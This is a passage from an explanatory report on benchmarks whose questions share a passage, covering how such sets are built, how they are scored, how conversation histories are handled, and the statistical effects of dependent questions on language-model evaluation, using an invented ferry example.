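# Benchmarks whose questions share a common context: how they are built and what they measure in language models

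## What a shared-context question set is and how one is built

A shared-context question set is a group of two or more test questions that refer to the same passage, image, table, conversation or problem statement. A familiar example is a reading-comprehension exercise with several questions about one text. An isolated question, by contrast, includes all the information the test-taker needs. Many benchmarks for language models (fixed collections of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models) consist of shared-context sets, though the usual score counts each question separately.

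Specialists in educational measurement call a shared-context question set a testlet. Wainer and Kiely (1987, cited by the American testing organisation NWEA) define it as a group of test questions on a single theme. In *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning*, Haladyna (2022) ranks the testlet above all other objectively scored formats because it suits tests of applied knowledge, but adds that it is difficult to design. Testlets also need their own statistical methods, because answers to questions on the same text tend to be right or wrong together.

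Early question sets for machines were small. MCTest, from 2013, had 500 children's stories and 2,000 questions. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) used a larger source, the English exams that Chinese pupils take between the ages of 12 and 18. The team collected exam passages from three public websites, removed everything that depended on pictures, tables or underlining, and kept 27,933 passages with 97,687 multiple-choice questions, about three and a half per passage. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) instead commissioned new questions on articles and stories averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Two writers read each text in full and wrote ten questions each. After checks for ambiguity, 6,737 questions on 381 texts remained. In both datasets, questions share a text, but each is meant to be answerable without the others. In conversational datasets such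 as QuAC and CoQA, a question can depend on earlier parts of the conversation.

### One passage, four questions

A small invented example shows the ways in which a question can lean on its neighbours.

> Three sisters run a ferry, and on Saturday each steered one crossing. The rota gave Ada the morning, Berit noon and Clara the evening. Clara dislikes steering in the dark, so she and Berit swapped. A crossing pays Ada 50 crowns, Berit 60 and Clara 45.

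| Question | What it depends on | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who steered the morning crossing? | the passage only | Ada |
| And the noon one? | the wording of an earlier question | Clara |
| How much did the sister who steered at noon earn for it? | an earlier answer, as an input | 45 crowns |
| Who steered the evening crossing? | the other answers, which constrain it | Berit |

The morning question can be understood without the other three, but "And the noon one?" depends on the morning question. From the passage alone, it could be about who steered, whom the rota named or what the crossing paid. The reader needs the earlier question to understand it, but not the earlier answer. Someone who wrongly believes that Berit steered in the morning still understands "And the noon one?" A pronoun can make the answer necessary too. If the second question had been "How much did she earn?", the reader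 would need the earlier answer to know who "she" is.

The pay question is clear on its own, but to answer it the test-taker must know that Clara steered at noon, either from the previous answer or by working it out again. Haladyna's outline of a testlet about painting a wall has the same structure. The wall measures 15 square meters, and a pint of paint covers 7 to 9 square meters and costs 100 lira. The test-taker must say how much paint to buy, and then what it will cost. Two pints cover between 14 and 18 square meters, so they may be enough, but only three are certain to be. The cost is therefore 200 or 300 lira, depending on the first answer, and a benchmark with a single answer key would have to settle this ambiguity.

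A model can answer the evening question from the rota and the swap, without using any earlier answer. But each sister steered one crossing, so the answers for morning, noon and evening must be three different names. A model that answers "Berit" for both noon and evening has made at least one mistake, and a grader can see this without the answer key.

Each kind of dependence could test an ability that an isolated question does not. An elliptical question might test whether a model tracks what "one" or "she" refers to, a chained question whether it carries a result forward, and a constrained question whether it stays consistent with itself. These hypotheses can be checked. If tracking referents is a separate skill, some models that can answer "Who steered the noon crossing?" will fail on "And the noon one?" If carrying results forward is separate, some models will name Clara and correctly look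 up her pay when asked for it directly, but still miss the pay question. Failing the pay question alone proves neither hypothesis, because the model may have misread the swap.

A benchmark format can appear to require a new skill and still rank models much as older formats do. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compared how 32 question-answering benchmarks ranked 20 modelling approaches from 2016 to 2020. Benchmarks built for numerical or multi-step reasoning ranked the approaches in much the same order as general reading benchmarks did. The artificial bAbI tasks, generated by a program from a toy world, were an exception. The approaches tested are much older than today's language models, but the same caution applies to any new format.

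### Alone, together or turn by turn

A tester can put the ferry questions to a model in three ways. *Asking alone* means sending each question in a fresh prompt with only the passage. *Asking together* means sending the passage and all four questions in one prompt and getting one reply. *Asking turn by turn* means sending the questions one at a time in a single conversation, where the model can still see the earlier turns.

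Asking the questions separately, all together or turn by turn changes the task. "And the noon one?" is unanswerable alone, so the tester has to rewrite it as "Who steered the noon crossing?" A comparison with the other two formats then mixes the effect of the accompanying questions with the effect of the new wording. The pay question, asked alone, also requires the model to work out who steered at noon. When all four questions are given together, the model can read the evening question before answering the noon one, and may notice the swap as a result. In a turn-by-turn conversation, it cannot see later questions.

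The way questions are grouped also varies for human test-takers. For QuALITY, Pang and colleagues ran one check in which annotators saw single questions from different passages and had 45 seconds for each, and another in which annotators read one passage at their own pace and answered all 20 of its questions. The checks were designed to compare hurried with careful reading, so they did not separately measure the effect of grouping.

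USMLE's *Multiple-Choice Questions*, a guide for candidates in the American medical licensing exam, describes sets of two or three questions on one patient that candidates may answer in any order, and sequential sets in which moving on locks the previous answer. An example from the item-writing guide of the National Board of Medical Examiners, NBME (2021), shows why the answer is locked. A woman has a hot, swollen knee, and the candidate must choose the next diagnostic step. The right choice is arthrocentesis, drawing fluid from the joint. The text before the next question reports that doctors have done the arthrocentesis and gives the results, so a candidate who could go back could copy the answer. NBME wants this disclosure because the new information brings the test-taker "back to baseline", so someone who chose blood cultures starts the second question level with everyone else.

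### Whose answers the model sees

Turn-by-turn tests of language models face the same decision. The tester can fill the earlier turns with the benchmark's own correct answers (a *reference history*) or leave in them whatever the model replied, right or wrong (its *own history*). Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, write the difference as a formula. Let P be the passage, Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ the questions, A₁ and A₂ the model's answers and R₁ and R₂ the reference answers. For the pay question, a model M with a reference history produces

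A₃ = M(P, Q₁, R₁, Q₂, R₂, Q₃),

and with its own history

A₃ = M(P, Q₁, A₁, Q₂, A₂, Q₃).

Suppose a model overlooks the swap and says that Berit steered at noon. If its own answers stay in the history, it will probably go on to say that she earned 60 crowns and that Clara steered in the evening, so one misreading leads to three wrong answers. With a reference history, the tester replaces "Berit" with "Clara" before asking the pay question, and the model may well get both remaining questions right. It may even get the evening question right just by elimination, because the history already gives Ada and Clara as correct answers and only one sister is left.

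A reference history is convenient because the questions always fit it, but no user ever provides one. *Consistency Training by Synthetic Question Generation for Conversational Question Answering* (2024) labels systems that rely on one "Unrealistic Settings". An own history has a different flaw. Each question was written to follow a particular answer, and the model may have given another. Li and colleagues examined 100 conversations from QuAC with the best system they had, and found that 23% of the questions stopped making sense when the history contained the system's own answers. In 44.0% of these broken questions, a pronoun or phrase had lost its referent. In one conversation, the questioner asks for a band's first song and then "How did it fare?", but the system had replied that it could not answer the first question, so "it" referred to nothing. Another 39.1% no longer fitted the conversation,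 and in 16.9% the correct answer itself had changed. Among the lost referents, 37.0% arose because the system had given a different but correct answer to an open question.

The choice of history can change how models rank. Li and colleagues scored answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. With reference histories, GraphFlow, a system of that period, beat a simple BERT baseline by 64.9 to 63.2. With their own histories, GraphFlow fell to 49.6 and BERT to 54.6. When people held live conversations with the systems and other people judged the answers, BERT was again slightly ahead, with 82.6% correct against 81.0%. This is not a clean comparison of histories, because the live questioners asked their own questions. The systems were also limited to copying text from the passage. Still, the results show that a ranking under reference histories may not hold in actual use.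 Li and colleagues also tried to repair the broken questions automatically by replacing stray pronouns with the intended names. The scores moved by less than two points, so unclear pronouns explain little of the drop.

### Two basic scores

*Per-question accuracy* is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The *all-correct rate* is the share of question sets in which it answers every question correctly. The model that overlooked the swap scores one out of four on the ferry set with its own history and three out of four with a reference history. The set counts as a failure in the all-correct rate both times.

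Until a model makes a mistake, its own earlier answers match the reference answers, apart from wording. Its chance of getting the whole set right is therefore the same whether the history contains its own answers or the reference ones. The choice of history matters only after the first mistake, when it can raise or lower per-question accuracy.

Per-question accuracy and the all-correct rate don't determine each other. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in sets of four. If each mistake falls in a different set, 40% of the sets contain a mistake and the all-correct rate is 60%. If the mistakes are concentrated four to a set, the rate is 90%, and if they are independent, it is about 66% (0.9 to the fourth power). QuAC includes a measure similar to the all-correct rate. Its HEQ-Q is the share of questions on which the model does better than people, and its HEQ-D is the share of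 dialogues in which the model does so on every question.

School tests offer a rule in between. WestEd's *English Language Arts (ELA) Item Writing Guide and Item Exemplars* (2016) describes two-part questions in which Part A asks for an interpretation of a text and Part B asks for the evidence behind it. A correct Part A earns partial credit without Part B, but Part B earns nothing without Part A. In the ferry example, "45 crowns" would then count only if the model had also named Clara. The rule catches lucky guesses, but it also denies credit to a model that got the noon question wrong and then worked out the pay properly.

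### Rules for writing the questions

A question belongs in a set only if the test-taker needs the shared material to answer it. To check this, *OKBench* (2025), which builds tests from news articles, has human reviewers choose an answer from prior knowledge before they read the article. Pang and colleagues used a stricter check for QuALITY, counting a question as hard if most annotators limited to 45 seconds miss it and careful readers get it right. Half of the questions met this standard, but careful annotators judged that only 26.1% of the hard questions needed a third of the text or more. *L-Eval* (2023) likewise found that extracted paragraphs are enough to answer most QuALITY questions, and added new ones that require more, such as who speaks the longest dialogue.

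Current models can answer many questions without the passage, a weakness that human checks missed. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), whose main proposal is to pool the answer options of several questions, first gave three recent Google models the QuALITY questions with the passages deleted. At least two of the three models were correct on 49.7% of the 3,972 questions, compared with 15.6% expected from guessing. For RACE the figure was 64.4%. The models may have used the wording of the options, general knowledge or a memory of texts that have been public for years, and the test doesn't show which. In any of these cases, a check with human readers is no longer enough to establish that a question needs its passage, so writers of new sets have to include strong models in the deletion test.

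Questions on one text also tend to reveal each other's answers. WestEd calls this cueing, and *The Art and Science of Item Writing* (Schmauder, Daugherty and colleagues, 2025) advises writers to keep items distinct for the same reason. If the pay question had read "How much did Clara earn for the noon crossing?", it would have revealed the answer to the noon question. That would spoil the set if a tester gave all the questions together, but not if the tester asked each one alone or turn by turn in this order. Cueing occurs in real exams too. In the sample passage that Lai and colleagues print, a girl hands a letter back to the mailman, and one question asks why. She says she has no money, but the right answer is that she already knew what the letter said. All four options of the next question mention secret signs or their meaning, which gives a pupil who reads ahead a strong hint.

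The well-known list of rules that circulates as *Haladyna (2002)* includes keeping the content of each item independent of the others, but its section on formats recommends sets of items that depend on a common context. These recommendations are consistent if questions may depend on the same text but not on each other's answers. On this view, dependence between questions is a fault unless the writer intends it. WestEd accordingly asks writers to replace unclear pronouns with names, which would rule out much of what makes QuAC conversational.

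Questions can be made harder without chaining them together. The instructions for *GACC-Bench* (2026) ask for a single independent question that, for most of the abilities it tests, draws on two to six facts from the source, all of them necessary. *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese reasoning benchmark, generates sets of questions on one fixed background. Its instructions say that a planned dependency between questions counts only if the background text supports it. They also rule out near-duplicates and single questions that hide several separate tasks.

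The most explicit rule for chains comes from *The WoW* (Sun, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which turned textbooks, articles and other educational documents into *WoW*, a corpus of 188,000 problems for training language models. Most of the problems are open-ended and have several linked parts. Every subproblem after the first must need either the result of an earlier one or a combination of evidence that no earlier one has used, which rules out lists of questions that merely share a topic. A further check makes sure that the problem defines each symbol before using it and supplies every number a calculation needs. Sun and colleagues then keep only problems whose solutions combine at least two pieces of information and go beyond quotation or paraphrase, and whose later parts build on earlier results. This last requirement is stricter than the rule for writing subproblems, which also allows a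 part that relies only on a new combination of evidence. Training on the corpus raised the accuracy of three small models on held-out problems by 15.9, 5.2 and 2.8 points, but these gains do not isolate the effect of the chains.

"And the noon one?" qualifies under the writing rule because it is the first question to combine the rota with the swap. The pay question qualifies because answering it requires knowing who steered at noon. The evening question fails because it doesn't depend on any earlier answer and uses the rota and the swap a second time. Rejecting it is sensible when the goal is to teach a model to reason in steps, since it adds no step. But a test of consistency needs a question like this, which the model could answer independently and whose answer can contradict what it has already said.

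## What measurement theory says about dependent questions

In the ferry example, a single misreading of the swap led to three wrong answers. Three wrong answers on three different passages would be stronger evidence of poor reading, because the model would have had to make three separate mistakes. Several right answers on one passage are also weaker evidence of good reading than the same number spread across different passages, because a model can gain several points from one passage that happens to be easy for it.

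A set of five questions provides less information the more strongly a model's results on them are correlated. The set provides only as much information as one question if a model always gets all five right or all five wrong, and as much as five if the results are unrelated. Specialists in educational measurement built statistical models for the cases in between, and researchers who evaluate language models have more recently borrowed a simpler correction from the social sciences.

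### Local independence

Large exams often rely on item response theory, a family of statistical models that predict whether a person will answer a question correctly from the person's ability and the properties of the question. These models usually assume local independence. As Luo (2018), in *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods*, explains, this means that a person's answers to any two questions are independent once the analyst has accounted for ability. For a person of ability θ,

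P(both correct | θ) = P(first correct | θ) × P(second correct | θ).

Answers can be correlated across a whole school without breaking this rule. Good readers tend to get both questions right and poor readers tend to get both wrong, so the first answer helps predict the second. Among pupils of equal ability, the first answer shouldn't help. Questions about one passage often break the rule, which is called local dependence. A pupil who grew up near a ferry has an advantage on several questions at once, and one who overlooked the swap has a handicap on several, for reasons other than general reading ability. Ignoring local dependence makes an exam look more precise than it is, and Luo cites earlier studies in which it also put test-takers in the wrong performance category.

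Test writers grouped questions under one passage long before anyone modelled the drawbacks. They did so mostly for efficiency, according to Wainer, Bradlow and Wang (2010) in *What's a testlet and why do we need them?*. The name "testlet" comes from Wainer and Kiely (1987), in *Item Clusters and Computerized Adaptive Testing*, who were writing about exams in which a computer picks each question based on the answers so far. Nobody can check every combination of questions in such an exam in advance for cueing, which Wainer and Kiely called cross-information. They proposed that people write and check small bundles of questions, and that the computer choose between bundles. Haladyna used the plainer name "context-dependent item set" in 1992.

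### The testlet model

A bundle still violates local independence if its questions share a passage. Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1998), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, which appeared as a journal article the following year, dealt with this by adding one term to the standard model. In the form that Luo uses, the probability that person i correctly answers question j, which belongs to passage p, is

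Pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ − γᵢₚ))).

Here θᵢ is the person's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and the discrimination aⱼ describes how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. The new term, γᵢₚ, is specific to each person and passage. It varies across people around an average of zero but is the same for all of a person's answers on a passage. In this form, a positive γ makes the passage harder for that person. The variance of γ measures the strength of the local dependence, and if it is zero, the model reduces to the standard one.

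For example, people of ability 1 have a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 if there is no passage effect. Suppose two such questions share a passage, and γ is 1 for half of these people and −1 for the other half. The chance of getting either question right falls to 50% in the first half and rises to 88% in the second, averaging 69%. If the answers were independent, 48% of the group would get both questions right (0.69 squared). The actual share is 51%, the average of 0.50 squared and 0.88 squared, because people of the same ability now tend to get both questions right or both wrong.

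A passage that is hard for everyone does not affect γ, because that difficulty is included in b. Only the part of a passage's effect that differs between people of equal ability counts as local dependence.

Luo measured this effect in a Saudi Arabian college admission test, using 2,000 students' answers to 19 reading questions on four passages. A Bayesian fit gave γ variances of 0.104, 0.181, 0.058 and 0.557 for the four passages, and two other estimation methods gave similar results. Ability has a variance of 1 on the usual scale. A student who would have a 50% chance of answering a question of discrimination 1 correctly has a 44% chance if the third passage suits them worse than average by one standard deviation of γ. On the fourth passage, one standard deviation lowers the chance to 32%. Dependence can differ greatly between passages of a single exam, and a figure from one test does not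 reliably predict the dependence in another.

Bradlow and colleagues fitted the standard and extended models to data from the SAT, an American college admission test. In their simulations, the error in the standard model's stated precision depended on how much the passage effects varied and on how the test grouped its questions.

The testlet model needs many test-takers. Luo simulated tests of 30 questions in six sets. With 500 test-takers and a γ variance of 0.25, one estimation method gave improper results in 26 of 100 datasets and another failed to converge in 10, while the Bayesian method always converged. A benchmark rarely has results from 500 language models, let alone 500 unrelated ones. Fox, Wenzel and Klotzke point out in *The Bayesian Covariance Structure Model for Testlets* that the usual model also allows only positive dependence. Constrained questions can produce negative dependence.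 In the ferry set, Clara steered at noon and Berit in the evening. Test-takers who answer "Clara" to both questions get only the noon one right, and those who answer "Berit" to both get only the evening one right, so among these test-takers a right answer to one question goes with a wrong answer to the other.

### Error bars for a single model

Most benchmark reports cover only one model, so they have no population of test-takers from which to estimate γ. They can still account for grouped questions in the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error for grouped questions.

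Its derivation is short. Let n be the number of questions, sᵢ the score on question i, s̄ the average score and eᵢ = sᵢ − s̄ the deviation of one question from the average. The error of an average is the sum of the individual deviations divided by n, so its variance is the expected square of that sum divided by n². Squaring the sum gives one term for each question and a product for each pair of questions. Miller assumes that the passages are independent draws from a larger population, so the products for questions on different passages average out to zero. The products for questions on the same passage remain:

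SE² = (1/n²) × (Σ eᵢ² + Σ eᵢeⱼ).

The second sum covers every ordered pair of different questions on the same passage. Without it, the formula gives the naive standard error, which for right-or-wrong answers is √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n). If a model tends to get the questions on a passage right or wrong together, most of the products in the second sum are positive and the standard error is larger than the naive one.

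Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading benchmark whose questions often require counting or arithmetic, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one (1.34 against 0.44 points). On RACE-H, the senior high school part of RACE, it was 1.10 times as large. On MGSM, where each group contains translations of one maths problem rather than questions on one passage, it was 1.88 times as large. Miller concludes that the published confidence intervals for the Llama 3 models on reading benchmarks are probably too narrow because they ignore the grouping.

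The square of this ratio is the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would give the same precision. DROP has a design effect of about 9.3, so its 9,622 questions give an effective sample size of about 1,030. RACE-H has a design effect of about 1.2, so its 3,498 questions give an effective sample size of about 2,890. RACE-H therefore has the larger effective sample with little more than a third of the questions. One reason is that DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H about three. Answers to questions on the same passage also seem to be more strongly correlated in DROP. If every passage had the same number of questions, the ratios would imply a within-passage correlation of about 0.5 for DROP and 0.1 for RACE-H.

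These correlations are broader than the local dependence in the testlet model. When a language model does badly on a passage, the passage may be hard for every model or only for this one. The testlet model represents difficulty shared by all models with b and difficulty specific to one model with γ, but we can't separate the two using one model's scores. The clustered standard error should include both, and it does, because either one makes the score depend on which passages the test happened to contain.

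### A worked example

Suppose that a benchmark has 50 passages with 5 questions each, that a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, and that two answers on the same passage have a correlation of 0.3. With m questions on every passage and a correlation of ρ, each question has m − 1 neighbours, and the formula simplifies to

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2.

The 250 questions give about as much precision as 114 independent ones (250/2.2). The naive standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/250), or about 0.025, and the clustered one is √(0.8 × 0.2/114), or about 0.038. The 95% confidence interval widens from 75–85% to about 73–87%. The table compares this benchmark with other designs with the same accuracy and correlation.

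| Passages | Questions per passage | Total questions | Effective sample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 250 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 114 | 0.038 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 227 | 0.027 |

Doubling the number of passages helps much more than quadrupling the number of questions on each. With 50 passages and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample cannot exceed 167 (50/0.3), however many questions the writers add. Extra questions on a passage can still be worth adding if they take little effort to write or if the benchmark is meant to test how answers fit together.

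Comparing two models on the same questions is often more precise than measuring either one. Miller recommends applying the clustered formula to the difference between the two scores on each question, which cancels out any passage difficulty that affects both models equally. The differences still reflect the tendency of some passages to favour one model over the other, which is much like γ in the testlet model. In one of Miller's examples, a benchmark needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three percentage points. If the differences had a design effect of 2.2, it would need about 2,130 questions, or more than 400 passages of five questions each.

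Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the decision to use the larger standard error depends on how the data came about. Correlation within passages is not enough reason by itself. One good reason is that the population of interest contains groups missing from the sample. In one of their simulations, which estimated the average effect of a treatment, the sample included people from all 100 groups in the population. The ordinary standard error of 0.004 was accurate, while the clustered one was 0.100.

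A benchmark score's standard error needs to allow for the choice of passages only if the score is treated as a measure of reading in general, rather than of how a model did on these 50 passages. In that case, even the clustered standard error may be too small, because it accounts for chance in the selection of passages but not for bias, and benchmark writers don't pick their passages at random from everything people read.

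### When there are too few passages

The sum in brackets in Miller's formula can also be computed by adding up the deviations eᵢ on each passage, squaring each total and adding the squares. A benchmark with 10 passages therefore provides only 10 numbers from which to estimate the variance, even if each passage has 50 questions.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using the formula on small benchmarks. Both the naive and the clustered confidence intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent values approximately follows a bell curve. With few data points, this approximation can fail badly. If a model answers every question correctly, all the deviations are zero, so the interval has zero width even though the model's true accuracy is still uncertain.

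For grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of possible accuracies and gives more weight to those that fit the results:

θ ~ Beta(1, 1) and d ~ Gamma(1, 1)

θₜ ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

y ~ Bernoulli(θₜ).

In this model, θ is the language model's overall accuracy, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any answers are seen. Each passage t has its own accuracy θₜ, which varies around θ by an amount that depends on the number d. A large d keeps every θₜ close to θ, while a small d makes the language model do very well on some passages and very badly on others. Each answer y is right with probability θₜ. Two answers on the same passage therefore have a correlation of 1/(1 + d), so the correlation of 0.3 in the worked example corresponds to a d of about 2.3.

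To calculate an interval, the analyst draws many random pairs of θ and d and weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of right answers on every passage. The middle 95% of the weighted θ values is the interval. Bowyer and colleagues provide a short program for this, which takes far less compute than running the benchmark.

They tested the methods on simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 data points. At each size, they drew 100 true accuracies, simulated 200 datasets for each one and counted how often the intervals contained the true value. On small datasets, both the naive and the clustered intervals missed it too often. Only the Bayesian model with passages produced intervals that contained it at the right rate across the sizes. The problem also occurs with independent questions. In a separate simulation with 100 of them, nominal 95% intervals based on the central limit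 theorem contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian model, because the simulated data came from the same distributions that the model assumes. These distributions also produce very strong grouping, with a within-passage correlation above 0.3 in about 90% of the simulated benchmarks, whereas the ratio for RACE-H suggests a correlation of about 0.1. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated their simulations with accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than those based on the central limit theorem.

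Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual methods for thousands of examples, so using them on a benchmark as large as RACE-H, with 1,045 passages, is not in dispute. They deliberately set no exact threshold, and the worked example, with 250 questions on 50 passages, is a borderline case. Calculating both intervals would be sensible for a benchmark of that size.

### Passages, models and repeated answers

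So far, this report has used "dependence" to mean that one model's results on questions about the same passage resemble each other. This affects how well a benchmark score predicts results on new passages. Researchers also use the word when different models tend to get the same questions right. They use it in a third sense when one model takes the whole benchmark repeatedly and tends to get certain questions right in the same runs.

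One kind of dependence can occur without the others. For example, a model might always answer every question on easy passages correctly and every question on hard passages wrongly. Its results would be completely grouped by passage, but no two questions would vary together across repeated runs, because its results would never change.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied repeated answers by the same model. Ali made 12 test runs with five small models, each with 30 to 100 passes through a set of questions. Every answer had its own random seed, the number that determines the random choices a model makes while writing. Ali kept the questions that a model answered correctly in some passes but not in others, and calculated how strongly each pair of these questions was correlated across passes.

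Ali looked for a pattern across all these correlations at once using the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which is large when many questions tend to be right or wrong in the same passes. For q unrelated questions and r passes, chance alone produces eigenvalues up to about (1 + √(q/r))². The correlation matrix for Llama-3-8B, for example, covered 173 questions and 100 passes, so the limit was 5.36. Its largest eigenvalue was 4.97. None of the 12 runs exceeded its limit.

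The result was different when the questions in a pass had something in common. When all the questions in a pass shared one seed, the largest eigenvalue for Qwen2.5-7B was 10.00, above the limit of 2.69. The shared random numbers pushed many answers in the same pass towards the same letter. Putting the same five solved examples before every question in a pass also created a pattern in both models that Ali tested this way. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters of the examples.

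Exams for people have a similar problem. Wang, Berger and Burdick (2013), in *Bayesian Analysis of Dynamic Item Response Models in Educational Testing*, modelled the reading tests of 1,983 pupils with one effect for the article and another for the day, because a pupil who is ill may do badly on every article that day. A shared seed or set of examples is like the day in that it affects all the answers in a pass, whatever the questions are about.

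Ali's results do not show that questions on one passage are independent, because the questions tested did not share a passage. They came from MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and GSM8K (school maths problems). The test can also miss small groups of linked questions. When Ali added an artificial link between nine questions, with a correlation of 0.2 in the underlying scores, the test detected it in at most 24% of simulations. Five questions on one passage would be an even smaller group.

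Even when questions share a passage, though, asking each one alone with its own seed should give independent answers across passes. Suppose a model overlooks the swap in the ferry passage 30% of the time. If the questions are asked separately, it may overlook the swap when answering about noon and notice it when answering about the evening, since it reads the passage anew each time. If it answers them all in one reply, a single misreading can make several answers wrong. Repeating a set many times in both formats would therefore show how much dependence comes from answering the questions in one reply, and whether the all-correct rate changes only because mistakes fall in the same replies.

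Dependence between models has other causes. Ali gave 500 MMLU questions to 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern followed the letter of the correct answer. This pattern depended heavily on one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose "A" in 81% of its replies. Ali then rotated the answer options and counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four orders. Only a borderline pattern remained, and it depended on a few models, including near-duplicates such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both problems can affect a testlet model fitted to benchmark results. Related models are not independent test-takers, and a preference for one letter could look like a passage effect if the correct answers on a passage often have the same letter.

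### Dependence over a long conversation

Tasks in a single conversation might affect each other even when their contexts differ, for example if earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this dependence over time from the grouping that Miller corrects for. It uses a hidden Markov model, in which the conversation is in one of several unobserved states during each task. Each state has its own success rate for each type of task, and after each task the conversation stays in its state or moves to another with fixed probabilities.

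They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 a series of reading questions in one conversation and a series of programming tasks in another, with earlier tasks and replies kept in view. They chose the number of states by fitting the statistical model to the first 70% of each series and checking how well it predicted the rest. For Claude's reading questions they chose three states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. The conversation had a 94–98% chance of staying in the same state from one question to the next. The interval for Claude's reliability was much wider than the one from a statistical model that treats the answers as independent.

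The evidence that Claude's answers depended on each other over time is weak. On the held-out questions, using three states in the hidden Markov model improved the log predicted probability only from −72.427 to −72.215, which makes the results about 1.24 times as probable. For GPT-5.2's reading questions and Claude's programming tasks, a single state predicted best. Shuffling the order of Claude's reading results should have removed any dependence over time and narrowed the interval, but the interval widened slightly, from 0.218 to 0.228. The hidden Markov model also gave a much wider interval than the independent model on simulated data with no dependence (0.146 against 0.026). Much of the extra width may therefore come from the model's flexibility.

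The reading series also included questions from RACE-H, several of which can share a passage. If these questions were adjacent, errors caused by a hard passage could look like a temporary drop in the model's reliability during the conversation. Asking each question in a fresh prompt would help to distinguish these explanations, but Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues compared only different statistical models of the same conversations.

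### Correlation and the use of context

None of these methods can establish whether a model uses the shared context. A strong correlation within passages may arise because the model understands some passages and misreads others. But a model that ignores the passages could produce the same correlation if it knows some of the topics well or remembers some of the texts from training. A weak correlation would be expected both from a model that guesses every answer and from one that understands every passage but makes occasional unrelated mistakes.

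Accuracy can distinguish a model that reads the context carefully from one that guesses, but not from one that remembers the text. A model that reads and a model that remembers can produce the same table of right and wrong answers, and every formula above starts from such a table. To tell these two apart, a tester has to change or remove the context and see whether the answers change.

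## Experiments that take away the passage or the earlier questions

Context removal means asking the same questions with and without the shared material and comparing the scores. If a model that hasn't seen the ferry passage can name the sister who steered at noon, its correct answer with the passage is not evidence that it used the passage. When accuracy falls from A to B without the context, the share of accuracy lost is (A − B)/A.

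Guessing limits the share of its accuracy that a model can lose when the passage is removed. A model that scores 90% on four-option questions with the passage and can only guess without it still scores 25%, so it loses 72% of its accuracy. A loss near zero means the model didn't need the context to answer, though it may still have used it when it was there.

### Human reading tests without the passage

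Researchers gave people reading questions without the passages long before they tried this with language models. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave undergraduates SAT reading questions with the passages deleted, and the students scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores also did better without the passages. Katz and colleagues concluded that the questions substantially measure something other than reading comprehension. Freedle and Kostin disputed this in 1994, and the original team replied in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, stressing the high correlation between scores with and without passages. That correlation doesn't settle the dispute, because good readers tend to have large vocabularies and to reason well, which also helps them answer from the questions alone. The two scores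 would therefore be correlated even if the complete test measured mostly comprehension.

In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) gave sets of questions without the passages to verbally able students at eight secondary schools, then asked about their strategies. According to Education Week (1994), the 350 students scored above chance but did worse than 10,000 test-takers who had the passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. The gap may understate how much the passages help, because the students without them were an able group.

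The most common and most effective strategies were to choose answers that fitted the other questions and to reconstruct the passage's theme from the whole set. In the ferry set, the pay question alone shows that one of the sisters steered at noon and earned money for it. Deleting the passage from a shared-context set therefore leaves some of the context in the other questions, unless the tester asks each question separately.

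An average can also hide large differences between questions. Cheng and Gao (2002), in *Passage Dependence in Standardized Reading Comprehension*, tested two groups of Chinese university students on the College English Test without its passages. The groups averaged 39.91% and 28.89%, and most questions did need the passage, but 94% of the answers to one question were correct.

Such checks have never become standard, partly because they need a field trial with two groups of test-takers. *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests* proposes to make them routine by having language models answer the questions without the passage, and tries this on 79 questions about 12 passages from PIRLS, an international reading test for primary-school pupils. A model can't perfectly stand in for a child because it may know facts that a ten-year-old could only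 get from the text. This isn't a problem for language model benchmarks, where the model is the test-taker.

### Benchmarks without the passage, image or video

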